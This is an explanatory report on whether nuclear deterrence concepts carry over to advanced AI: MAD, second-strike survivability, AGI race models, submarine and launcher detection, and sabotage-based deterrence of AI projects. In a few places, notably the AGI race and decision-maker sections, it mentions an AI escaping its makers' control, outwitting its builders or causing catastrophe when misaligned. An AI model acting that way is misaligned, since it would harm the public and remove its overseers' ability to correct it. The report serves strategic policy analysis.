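# Deterrence and response thresholds for advanced AI misuse: what carries over from nuclear strategy to cyber, economic and geopolitical conflict

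## What deterrence is and what it needs to work

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other party expect to end up worse off if it acts than if it holds back. The practice is old, but most of the theory dates from the first decades of the nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union were acquiring the means to devastate each other. Strategists had to work out how a country could stay safe by threatening a war it did not want to fight.

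Their ideas now appear in arguments about advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond the 2026 frontier that can change what a state or group is able to do in war, sabotage or research. Some of these arguments concern AI misuse, meaning a state, group or person using AI to attack, coerce or sabotage others. Others concern a state that builds AI capable enough to let it dominate its rivals. An AI agent that does harm on nobody's orders is a separate problem, since it is not obvious whom to threaten. Besides the size of the weapons, nuclear deterrence depended on conditions that took years and a great deal of money to create. Whether it carries over to AI depends on whether those conditions do.

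### Threats and the promises inside them

A state can deter by punishment, threatening to retaliate after the act, or by denial, making the act unlikely to succeed. A bank uses punishment when it prosecutes every robber and denial when it installs a time-locked vault. In war the two overlap. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), pointed out that a defender with no hope of stopping an invasion may still have reason to fight, because resistance can make the invader lose more than the conquest is worth.

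Schelling chose the word "compellence" for threats meant to make somebody do something. It differs from deterrence mostly in timing and in who has to act. To deter, a state can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, leaving the other side to decide whether to cross. Compellence requires the state to start something painful that will stop only when the other side complies, so it needs a deadline and a definition of how much compliance is enough. "Go back" is a less clear demand than "stop where you are" because it doesn't specify how far.

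In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States went from trying to deter an action to trying to force its reversal. It had warned the Soviet Union against installing weapons on the island, but some part of the warning was apparently unclear or unconvincing, in Schelling's reading, and the Soviets installed missiles anyway. The United States then had to get them removed, which took a naval quarantine and a serious risk of war.

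Whether a threat deters depends on its credibility, which is the other side's belief that the threatener would carry it out. Some threats are credible in themselves. Schelling remarked that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. Carrying out a nuclear threat on an ally's behalf might destroy the country that made it, but the threat can still deter if the other side believes it, just as pedestrians can stop trucks by walking out in front of them.

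One way governments have tried to make such threats believable is to give up the option of backing down. Chiang Kai-shek put many of his best troops on Quemoy, an island from which they could hardly have withdrawn under fire, so that they would have to fight if attacked. Another way is to appear not quite in control. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling granted that such displays can work but doubted that a government with a reputation for responsibility could rely on them. He wanted a sequence of responses that did not depend on guessing a president's temper.

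Deterrence needs a promise as well as a threat, though people tend to forget the promise. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes "and if you stop, I won't". Strategists call this promise assurance. Without it, the threat gives the adversary no reason to hold back and can even provoke an attack, because an enemy who expects to be attacked whatever he does has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. Assurance is hard to believe while the party offering it keeps the means to break it. Schelling adds in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that a state using its power to hurt has to know what the adversary values, and that the adversary has to understand which conduct will bring the harm and which will avert it.

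The list has changed little since then. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) says deterrence needs a clearly communicated threat, costs that matter to the specific adversary, credibility, and reassurance that an adversary who complies will not be punished anyway. She notes that these requirements can conflict. For example, an automated response that nobody can halt might make a threat more credible but the promise of restraint less so.

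### Surviving the first blow

Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for the research institute RAND, that a country deters an attack with the force it would still have afterwards. A large arsenal that an enemy could destroy on the ground therefore deters very little. This argument has shaped the subject ever since. Wohlstetter was disagreeing with a wide range of Western statesmen and writers of the late 1950s, who thought the nuclear balance would remain stable more or less by itself because both sides had the bomb and war would be suicide.

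Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Rovere had assumed, without saying so, that the bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter put the chance of one bomber surviving a Soviet attack at around one in a million, even if the Air Force dispersed the bombers to ten places and put them in extremely strong shelters.

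A force able to strike second has to clear six hurdles, on Wohlstetter's count:

- It must run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without too many accidents or false alarms.
- It must survive the enemy's attack.
- Somebody must still be able to decide to retaliate and to get the order through.
- The surviving weapons must have the range and fuel to reach the enemy.
- They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
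- They must destroy their targets despite shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

Losses at each stage compound. For illustration, if a force had an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, and the chances were independent, only about a third of it would get through. The attacker can also study the weakest stage and choose when to strike. Wohlstetter also pointed out that, judging by recorded flying hours, only about four per cent of America's strategic bombers were in the air on average, including aircraft without bombs, though many people believed that a third were airborne and ready for combat at any time.

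Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States had it by 1967. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, another 656 launchers on 41 submarines, most of which were hidden at sea at any given time, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. Four hundred of these would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half its industry. McNamara called the ability to do this after a surprise attack "assured destruction", and he insisted that it had to be both real and believed.

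Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each side can destroy the other's society even after being attacked first, because enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. A first strike is therefore suicidal, and a leader who understands this has no reason to order one. A government confident that its weapons would survive also does not have to fire them early in a crisis for fear of losing them, so it can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

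MAD describes a situation, and military planners did not necessarily treat it as a policy to follow. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that he does not think the military ever espoused it as a doctrine. Officers wanted more flexible options than destroying cities. This matters for any analogy because two states can be mutually vulnerable while one or both look for a way out.

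### Why a shield could look like a threat

If retaliation keeps the peace, then anything that would blunt retaliation is dangerous, including a defence. Suppose one side builds a system that can shoot down a few hundred incoming missiles but would fail against several thousand. It would be nearly useless against a full-scale attack, but far more effective against the weakened retaliation of an enemy who had just lost most of his missiles on the ground. The rival therefore has to consider that the system makes a first strike more attractive, even if its owner sincerely calls it defensive. Denial can thus undermine the threat of punishment on which the other side relies, even though it sounds like the peaceful way to deter.

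McNamara accepted that the argument applied to his own country. A *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written after an October 1966 intelligence estimate, dealt with a proposed anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system called Nike-X. He reasoned that the Soviet Union needed an assured-destruction force just as the United States did. If an American shield threatened that force, the Soviets would enlarge it, and the United States would have spent the money without becoming safer. McNamara was already planning to respond in the same way to the missile defence the Soviets were building around Moscow. The American programmes in the memorandum included a new submarine missile, the Poseidon, on a faster schedule, and a version of Minuteman with three separately aimed warheads.

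He did not object to every defence. He estimated that a limited system might hold American deaths from a Chinese missile attack in the mid-1970s below two million, or save 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles from a heavy Soviet attack. Protecting missiles differs from protecting cities because it preserves the owner's ability to retaliate without reducing the rival's.

At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, McNamara argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). In a speech that September, published in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he called the problem the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". In the same speech he announced that the United States would deploy a missile defence, though not the heavy nationwide one he had argued against.

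Five years later the two governments wrote the argument into the ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972 (Department of State, 1972). The treaty barred each country from building a defence of its whole territory. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. The centres had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

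According to the letter, the aim was to curb competition in offensive arms and reduce the risk of war. This was to be achieved by leaving both populations exposed. Two hundred interceptors could do little against a force on the scale McNamara had described in 1967.

The negotiators also worried that a country could stay within the numerical limits while preparing to exceed them quickly. They therefore prohibited even a "base" for a nationwide defence, in particular large radars that could later guide interceptors. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. Each side checked on the other with its own satellites and similar means, which the treaty calls national technical means of verification. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or hide things from them. A standing commission dealt with doubts about compliance.

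The parties later cut the allowance to one area each. According to the Atomic Archive's entry *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the treaty entered into force on 3 October 1972, President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. For three decades the treaty could slow efforts to escape mutual vulnerability, though it could not make either side want to stay vulnerable.

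### How stable the balance was

Strategists use "strategic stability" to mean a balance that gives nobody a reason to use nuclear weapons first or to race for more of them. Luba Zatsepina adopts this definition in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026), a study of AI in nuclear decision-making. Crisis stability is narrower and concerns only the temptation to strike first when war already looks likely. Robert Jervis explains the danger in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991). If attacking first brings a large advantage and both sides think war is probable, even a peaceful government may attack because it believes it will otherwise be attacked.

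Scholars still disagree about how much credit MAD deserves for the absence of nuclear war. The realist Kenneth Waltz, Zatsepina's starting point, thought the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches zero". Wohlstetter argued that the probability depends on what those states do with their forces. The absence of nuclear war cannot settle the matter by itself, because it could result from a robust balance or from a fragile one and luck. Zatsepina also cites researchers who studied past near-misses and think the risk of inadvertent use was higher than people had supposed.

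Jervis had a different complaint, that arms controllers had become too interested in the weapons. He found it hard to name a war that both sides would have wanted to call off as soon as it began. States mostly fight over political aims. The usual analysis also compares striking first with striking second but leaves out the possibility of no war at all. A government that is content and expects a good future may hold back even when attacking first would bring an advantage, while one that expects its position to decay may attack for a slight advantage. Jervis thought the arms control literature had paid too little attention to preventive war, which a state starts because it fears what continued peace will bring.

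Stability between nuclear powers can also make smaller conflicts more likely. If neither side could rationally start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a small conventional one, which Glenn Snyder called the stability-instability paradox. Jervis replied that nobody can isolate one level of violence from the next. During the Cuban crisis, the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane convinced President Kennedy that the situation had become too dangerous to continue. It emerged only later that a local Soviet officer had acted against Moscow's wishes. On this view, leaders are deterred partly by the risk that events will escape everyone's control, and without that risk they might be tempted into bolder confrontations.

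Nuclear powers do not all mean the same thing by "deterrence." Zatsepina describes "strategic deterrence" in Russian doctrine as a continuous activity in peace and war that mixes military and non-military measures. Western theorists usually hold that deterrence has failed once force is in use. The same limited use of force may therefore count as deterrence to a Russian planner and as the start of a war to a Western one.

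### A threat and a promise in one inequality

Simple arithmetic shows how the threat and the promise depend on each other. The simplification is this report's own and does not come from any of the strategists named here.

Suppose an actor would gain G from some hostile act. If it acts, it expects a punishment costing C with probability p. If it holds back, there is still some probability q that it will suffer the same punishment, because the other side blames it wrongly or means to attack anyway. On average, then, acting is worth G − pC and holding back is worth −qC. The actor holds back when

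**(p − q) × C > G**

What deters is the gap between the two probabilities. A high chance of punishment is no use if the actor expects to be punished whatever it does. Take a gain of 10 and a punishment that costs 100:

| Case | p | q | (p − q) × C | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat, credible promise | 0.30 | 0.05 | 25 | 10 | Deterrence holds |
| Weak attribution | 0.12 | 0.05 | 7 | 10 | Deterrence fails |
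| Weak assurance | 0.30 | 0.25 | 5 | 10 | Deterrence fails |

Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered an act, with enough confidence to respond. When attribution is weak, the guilty party is more likely to escape punishment, so p falls. In the weak-attribution case, threatening a punishment of 143 or more would restore deterrence if the larger threat were just as believable, but often it would not be. Weak attribution may also raise q, since a victim who cannot tell its enemies apart may punish the wrong one. The table does not include this effect.

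The failure of assurance is the more interesting one because the threat is as strong as it was when deterrence worked, and only the promise has weakened. The punishment would now have to exceed 200, and if q rose to 0.30, no punishment would be enough. A government that responds by sounding more menacing may well raise q again and make the problem worse.

Denial lowers G, the expected gain. If attribution were weak but better defences cut G from 10 to 6, the left-hand side of 7 would be enough to deter.

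The inequality is a simplification. Every value in it is a belief held by the party to be deterred, which may be wrong, divided or not calculating at all. The inequality also assumes that the punishment is equally bad whether or not the actor moves first. The problem of crisis stability is that a first strike may destroy some of the weapons needed to retaliate. G also has to include any loss the actor thinks it would avoid by acting. A state that expects to decline in peacetime therefore has a larger G than one that only wants to gain, which is how the inequality covers Jervis's preventive war.

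### Deterring use and deterring development

A state worried about a rival's AI may want to prevent hostile uses of it, such as an attack on the state's power grid. Or it may want to prevent the rival from building AI that would bring dominance, however the rival then used it. Lonergan makes nearly the same distinction between deploying military AI and developing it, and expects development to be much harder to deter.

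Several of her reasons correspond to the conditions above. A government cannot state a clear threat about a capability that it cannot yet describe, and it has no reliable sign that a rival is close to a decisive threshold. Development also happens by degrees, and a state might have a very capable system long before its armed forces can use it well. If everyone expects an enormous strategic advantage, G is also enormous, and few punishments will outweigh it. She sees an opening in threatening the things that AI development needs, such as data centres, advanced chips and electricity. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a strategy of this type, called mutual assured AI malfunction.

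Schelling observed that a threat meant to stop something already under way is much like compellence. Since advanced AI is already being built, his work suggests that a state trying to halt a rival's programme would have to set a deadline and specify how much AI is too much. It would also have to convince the rival that giving in once would not lead to a second demand. Schelling thought this was harder to show in advance than a promise not to shoot someone who stays put.

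The nuclear record is less helpful here than the analogy's popularity suggests. MAD is a theory of why states do not use their weapons, and it did not stop them from building more. When the Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow, McNamara planned more and better warheads. A negotiated treaty that each side could verify from space eventually limited defences on both sides. The Cuban missile crisis is closer to a case of preventing a capability by threat, but the warning failed and the United States had to force the Soviet Union to remove its missiles.

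Lonergan is more hopeful about deterring particular uses of AI in particular situations, where a state can at least say what it is forbidding. She still expects problems, because the systems are opaque and it may be hard to prove that a violation was deliberate. She compares this with cyber operations, where the great powers have largely failed to deter one another from developing and using malicious capabilities in general, but have done better at deterring specific attacks in specific contexts.

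## Whether the conditions of mutual assured destruction hold for AI

Mutual assured destruction rested on conditions that both governments could mostly take for granted. Each could recognise a first strike and could observe and roughly count the other's forces, and only a few people could order an attack. Enough weapons were almost certain to survive a first strike to do immense damage in return. Advanced AI meets some of these conditions in part and others hardly at all. It might also make nuclear retaliation less certain, if it helped one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces.

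In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Rehman defends selective use of the nuclear analogy, arguing that strategists have no other theory as rich for thinking about mutual vulnerability and escalation. His main objections to the analogy concern what a rival could see and who would be in control.

### Recognising a first strike

Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars can then track the missile. Even so, early warning sometimes failed. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgement.

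It is hard to say what would count as a first strike with AI. If it is an attack that uses AI, how easily it can be recognised depends on the means of attack. A missile guided by AI looks like any other missile on radar, while an intrusion into a computer network may go unnoticed. But the decisive act might be building an AI so capable that nobody can catch up, and Rehman doubts that anyone could identify the moment this happened. He expects people to accept only gradually that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field, has arrived. Its effects might also be slow. Everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, whereas electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies.

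A superintelligent system might also produce a weapon that disables an enemy's command systems all at once. The victim would certainly notice the attack, but too late to deter it.

AI could help states recognise an ordinary nuclear attack. Horowitz points out that faster detection would give a leader more time to think. But developers have no large collection of real nuclear attacks on which to train the software. They would have to simulate them, and algorithms tend to fail unpredictably in situations that their training did not cover.

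### Counting the other side's capability

The superpowers could check each other's launchers by satellite. The first Soviet nuclear test left radioactive traces that British and American weather aircraft collected on paper filters, although some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the result. Rehman expects no comparable evidence for superintelligence. He doubts that either side's intelligence services could tell when a rival had begun intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their successors without human researchers.

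The physical inputs to AI are easier to observe. Data centres are large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and a government could try to count them and the chips inside. But the count would give only a rough idea of what the software can do, because developers can improve the software without changing the building. Counting missile silos is more informative because the number of silos limits how many missiles can be launched from them. The Chinese company DeepSeek startled American observers with how much it had achieved at low cost, and Rehman compares their reaction to the shock of the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

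### Who makes the decisions

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that, as far as is publicly known, the American president has sole authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons. The state also controlled the bomb's development, and the Manhattan Project's scientists worked in isolation. In AI, private companies now lead, and some publish models for anyone to download. Rehman adds that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its builders.

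The condition that only a few actors are involved may still roughly hold at the frontier, because few companies and states can afford to build the most capable AI systems. It holds much less well for the actors who could use those systems. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it already plans to attack North Korea's nuclear weapons with conventional ones. If an ally gave it AI that was much better at tracking targets, one more government could threaten a nuclear arsenal.

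Having fewer people involved is not always safer either, since it can remove someone in Petrov's position. Horowitz argues that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may use algorithms to reduce the number of people between themselves and a launch.

### Damage that falls on everyone

Nobody can estimate the damage from a future AI attack the way McNamara estimated the effect of 400 warheads, but it might be very large. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which could give states a reason to strike first. The prospect of damage deters a state from attacking only if the state expects to suffer that damage as a result of attacking.

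Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared disaster would not restrain anyone in an AI race, even if an AI that escaped control would ruin its builder along with everyone else. That situation looks like the purest form of mutual assured destruction (MAD), and Tan uses a simple model to compare the two.

In the nuclear case, a state considers a first strike. It has a probability π of disarming its rival and winning a prize worth V. If the strike fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. The strike itself costs I either way, and waiting is worth zero because peace continues. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the smallest prize that would justify the strike is

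**V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π**

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize has to be worth 102 if the chance of success is even and 910 if it is one in ten. The threshold also rises with the damage, which is consistent with deterrence theory.

In the AI case, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan takes to mean AI that can perform every human cognitive task at superhuman speed. Now π is the chance that the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and D is the cost to each state of a global catastrophe if it is not. The loser gets a share S of the prize. On average, the state that deploys first gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other gets SπV − (1 − π)D. Both suffer the catastrophe equally, so it drops out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better once the prize exceeds

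**V\* = I / ((1 − 2S)π)**

If the winner takes everything, S is zero and the numbers look like this:

| π | D | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 910 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9,010 | 10 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse leaves the AI column unchanged. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes large enough to make a state deploy but too small to make deployment worthwhile. For example, if the prize is 50, the loss from a catastrophe is 100 and the odds of catastrophe are even, a state expects to lose 26 by deploying first and 50 if its rival deploys first. It therefore deploys, though both states would be better off if neither did.

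Fear of a worse catastrophe can even make a state more willing to deploy first, if it thinks its own AI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own AI a 50 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40 per cent. With the damage from a catastrophe still set at 100, the threshold falls to minus 18, so the state would deploy first even if winning brought it nothing.

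### Whether the loser could retaliate

Tan concludes that an AGI race has no credible second strike, whether or not the winner's AI is aligned. If it is aligned, he argues, the winner will dominate its rival in every field, including militarily and economically, leaving the loser with a share close to zero and no means of retaliating. If it is misaligned, both are ruined and retaliation adds nothing.

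The contrast arises partly because a state that waits in the nuclear model gets continued peace, while a state that waits in the AI model faces a rival who deploys. A state certain that its enemy was about to launch missiles would also see little value in waiting, and the nuclear formula would apply to a state that believed both sides would hold back from AGI. Tan explicitly assumes that the race has already begun, and contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players can still decide whether to race. In their model, restraint can be stable if each side fears misalignment more than it values going first. The size of the catastrophe may therefore matter before a race but stop mattering once each side believes the other will go ahead regardless.

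The assumption that the loser keeps nothing is more doubtful, because a nuclear power that loses the race still has its nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib argue that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine because the invasion did not threaten America's existence, so a nuclear threat over it would not have been believable. If China won the AGI race, the United States could probably not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still do so over an invasion of its own territory. In their view, the loser could no longer police the world but could still defend itself, provided that its nuclear forces still work.

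S is larger if the loser keeps part of the prize. At even odds and a cost of 1, Tan's threshold for deploying first rises from 2 to 4 if the loser keeps a quarter of the prize, and to 10 if it keeps 40 per cent. This slows the race, but the threshold still doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe.

Retaliation works differently because it falls on the winner. Tan's paper does not include retaliation, but adding it takes only one more term. Suppose a winner that tries to conquer the loser has a probability r of suffering nuclear retaliation that does damage R. If the winner would otherwise take everything, the threshold becomes I/π + rR. With even odds and damage of 100, a 50 per cent chance of retaliation raises the threshold from 2 to 52, while a 10 per cent chance raises it only to 12. Tan finds that a large enough cost imposed on the deploying state alone would close the suicide region,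 though he is considering legal liability rather than nuclear retaliation.

But the loser would probably retaliate only against an attempt at conquest, so the winner could avoid retaliation by taking only the parts of the prize that nobody would start a nuclear war over. Nuclear weapons can therefore limit what a state gains by winning the race without giving it much reason to stay out. Even this limit depends on r, and therefore on whether the loser's weapons would survive an enemy with much better AI.

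### Finding submarines

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will eliminate nuclear states' ability to retaliate after a first strike. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 and discussed the technical details in an interview with 80,000 Hours that November. They say a state could prevent retaliation in three ways, by destroying all of its rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), disabling the rival's command systems, or improving its own missile defences enough to stop any remaining weapons. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he says he believes a large AI lead could make such an attack practical.

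Submarines are the hardest target. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. An attacker would need to detect and track every submarine on patrol, pass the positions to its weapons and destroy all the submarines within minutes. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor would deny the attacker a meaningful victory.

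AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, such as sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull changes the local magnetic field, and satellites. Pimpale proposes two satellite constellations. One would use radar to look for the wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. The other would use lasers, which he says can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would give only temporary sightings, so he would use underwater drones for continuous tracking.

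The drones are the weak point of this plan. They have little room for batteries and trouble communicating through water. Horowitz thinks that monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI. A defender can jam the sensors, sabotage them or fool them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Rehman adds that decoy drones could imitate a submarine's movements.

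*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an attacker who knows only a submarine's rough position might have to bombard large areas of sea to be confident of destroying it. This would use up warheads, which is a severe constraint for China because it has around 600 in total.

The compounding losses that Wohlstetter feared for the defender now work against the attacker. For example, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten, if the chances were independent. They might not be, because a breakthrough in sensing could expose the whole fleet at once.

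The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a partial precedent. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy was at times good at tracking them, but never good enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

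### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and software could learn to recognise the trucks partly from pictures of military parades. Pimpale notes that the radar satellites he describes could also search for the trucks at night and through cloud, when they have traditionally moved.

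The attacker has to find the mobile launchers, send their locations to its weapons and hit them before they drive away. If a launcher can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, it could be anywhere within an area of about 310 square kilometres ten minutes after the last sighting, and about 2,800 after half an hour. Doubling the launcher's speed would make that area four times larger. Continuous tracking and faster missiles reduce the area that the attacker has to bombard.

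Defenders therefore have cheap countermeasures, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy think matter a great deal. A country does not need advanced AI to cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks or buy better engines. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites, though that would itself be a provocation.

### Disabling command systems

A state that could not find its rival's weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in American nuclear command and control, and Rehman counts more than 250. Some command bunkers are around 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, and AI can do little to change that.

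A cyberattack is the more plausible route, and Winter-Levy calls it the hardest part of the dispute to assess. The attacker would probably need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and the longer it stayed inside them, the more likely the defender would be to notice and take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. For the same reason, the attacker could not test its malware on the real target and would have to practise on a model based on whatever it knew about the other side's secret systems.

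Writing after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could discover software vulnerabilities, Pimpale still thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack an early-warning system outright, but he believes an attacker could confuse or delay it. Even a delay could help the attacker if it gave them time to destroy submarines and launchers.

But cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, to open if they judge that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the authority to launch if its leaders did not respond, although accounts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

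### Shooting down what is left

A missile defence would have to detect a launch, follow perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, separate warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions American discussions of a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could make it easier to tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from the rival's missile tests, which the rival could stage to mislead it.

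Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, ready to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. This would revive an American plan from the 1980s called Brilliant Pebbles. A rival could bypass such a shield with a nuclear-armed underwater drone, such as the Poseidon that Russia is developing, or by smuggling weapons into its enemy's territory in advance.

The attacker in Pimpale's scenario would also have to destroy missiles in hardened silos and overcome leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. He thinks greater accuracy could help with both. If missiles land within metres of a silo, smaller warheads can destroy it with much less fallout, and he suggests deaths might fall from millions to tens of thousands. A leader might find that number easier to accept, which could make a strike more likely.

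### Whether AI would make it affordable

Pimpale argues that all of this is physically possible and that the obstacle has been cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country can always overwhelm its rival's defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. He believes AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

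But his example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would only bring their cost down to that of the missiles, before allowing for misses or decoys.

Even the tenfold reduction is hard to get from Pimpale's evidence. He looks at two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which put 28 to 48 per cent of their spending into research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent into overheads such as legal and financial work. If AI did all of that for free, production costs of 31 to 51 per cent would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. AI would also have to remove most of the production costs. Some of those are for engineering work, and Pimpale points out that certain components sell for far more than their materials cost, but the gap to a tenfold reduction is large.

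He is more persuasive about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to answer each new method of detection, as they have for decades, which assumes that they have time. Lalwani concedes that if AI improved very suddenly, the conclusion about deterrence could change. A paper from OpenAI presents a thought experiment, not a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster by 2030. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines. Under that assumption, before the last one first went to sea, detection science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires.

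Horowitz thinks that the available evidence cannot settle the dispute and that the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all advanced faster than most experts assume. The answer may also depend on which two countries are involved. North Korea's small arsenal is much more exposed than Russia's, and the Russian case matters most for MAD.

A government considering a first strike would need good technology and great confidence that the strike would succeed. In Tan's nuclear formula, if retaliation would mean a loss of 100, the gain needed to justify a first strike is still about 12 when the attacker is 90 per cent sure of success. It falls to about 2 only at 99 per cent. A president who was told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon could test the claim only by attacking.

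### What states may do while they are unsure

AI could make it harder to be confident that a first strike would succeed. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through the enemy's deceptions. That would help hidden weapons survive. Rehman is less comfortable with these methods because they could also feed false images into early-warning systems or imitate the voice of someone in the nuclear chain of command. Uncertainty about who is ahead might make leaders too cautious to strike first, or make them build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

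The fear of losing a second-strike capability can do harm long before any state loses it. Pimpale expects worried states to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. They might also target the rival's AI and chip industries, the approach behind mutual assured AI malfunction. Goldstein and Salib suggest that some states might give more officers the authority to launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the order. These measures would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of accidental war.

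Horowitz expects the states least sure of their second-strike capability to take such risks first. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, and thinks Russia's interest in unmanned nuclear weapons fits the same pattern. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

People often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, before experience makes their expectations realistic. Horowitz considers the early period of overconfidence the most dangerous for nuclear stability. During that period, a government might take risks in a crisis because it believed its AI could detect the other side's forces, whether or not it could.

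## Deterring the building of dominant AI by threatening sabotage

If the winner of an AI race might become too strong to resist, its rivals have a reason to stop it before it wins. *Superintelligence Strategy*, released in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds on this reasoning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their central idea is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper also proposes stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and staying competitive.

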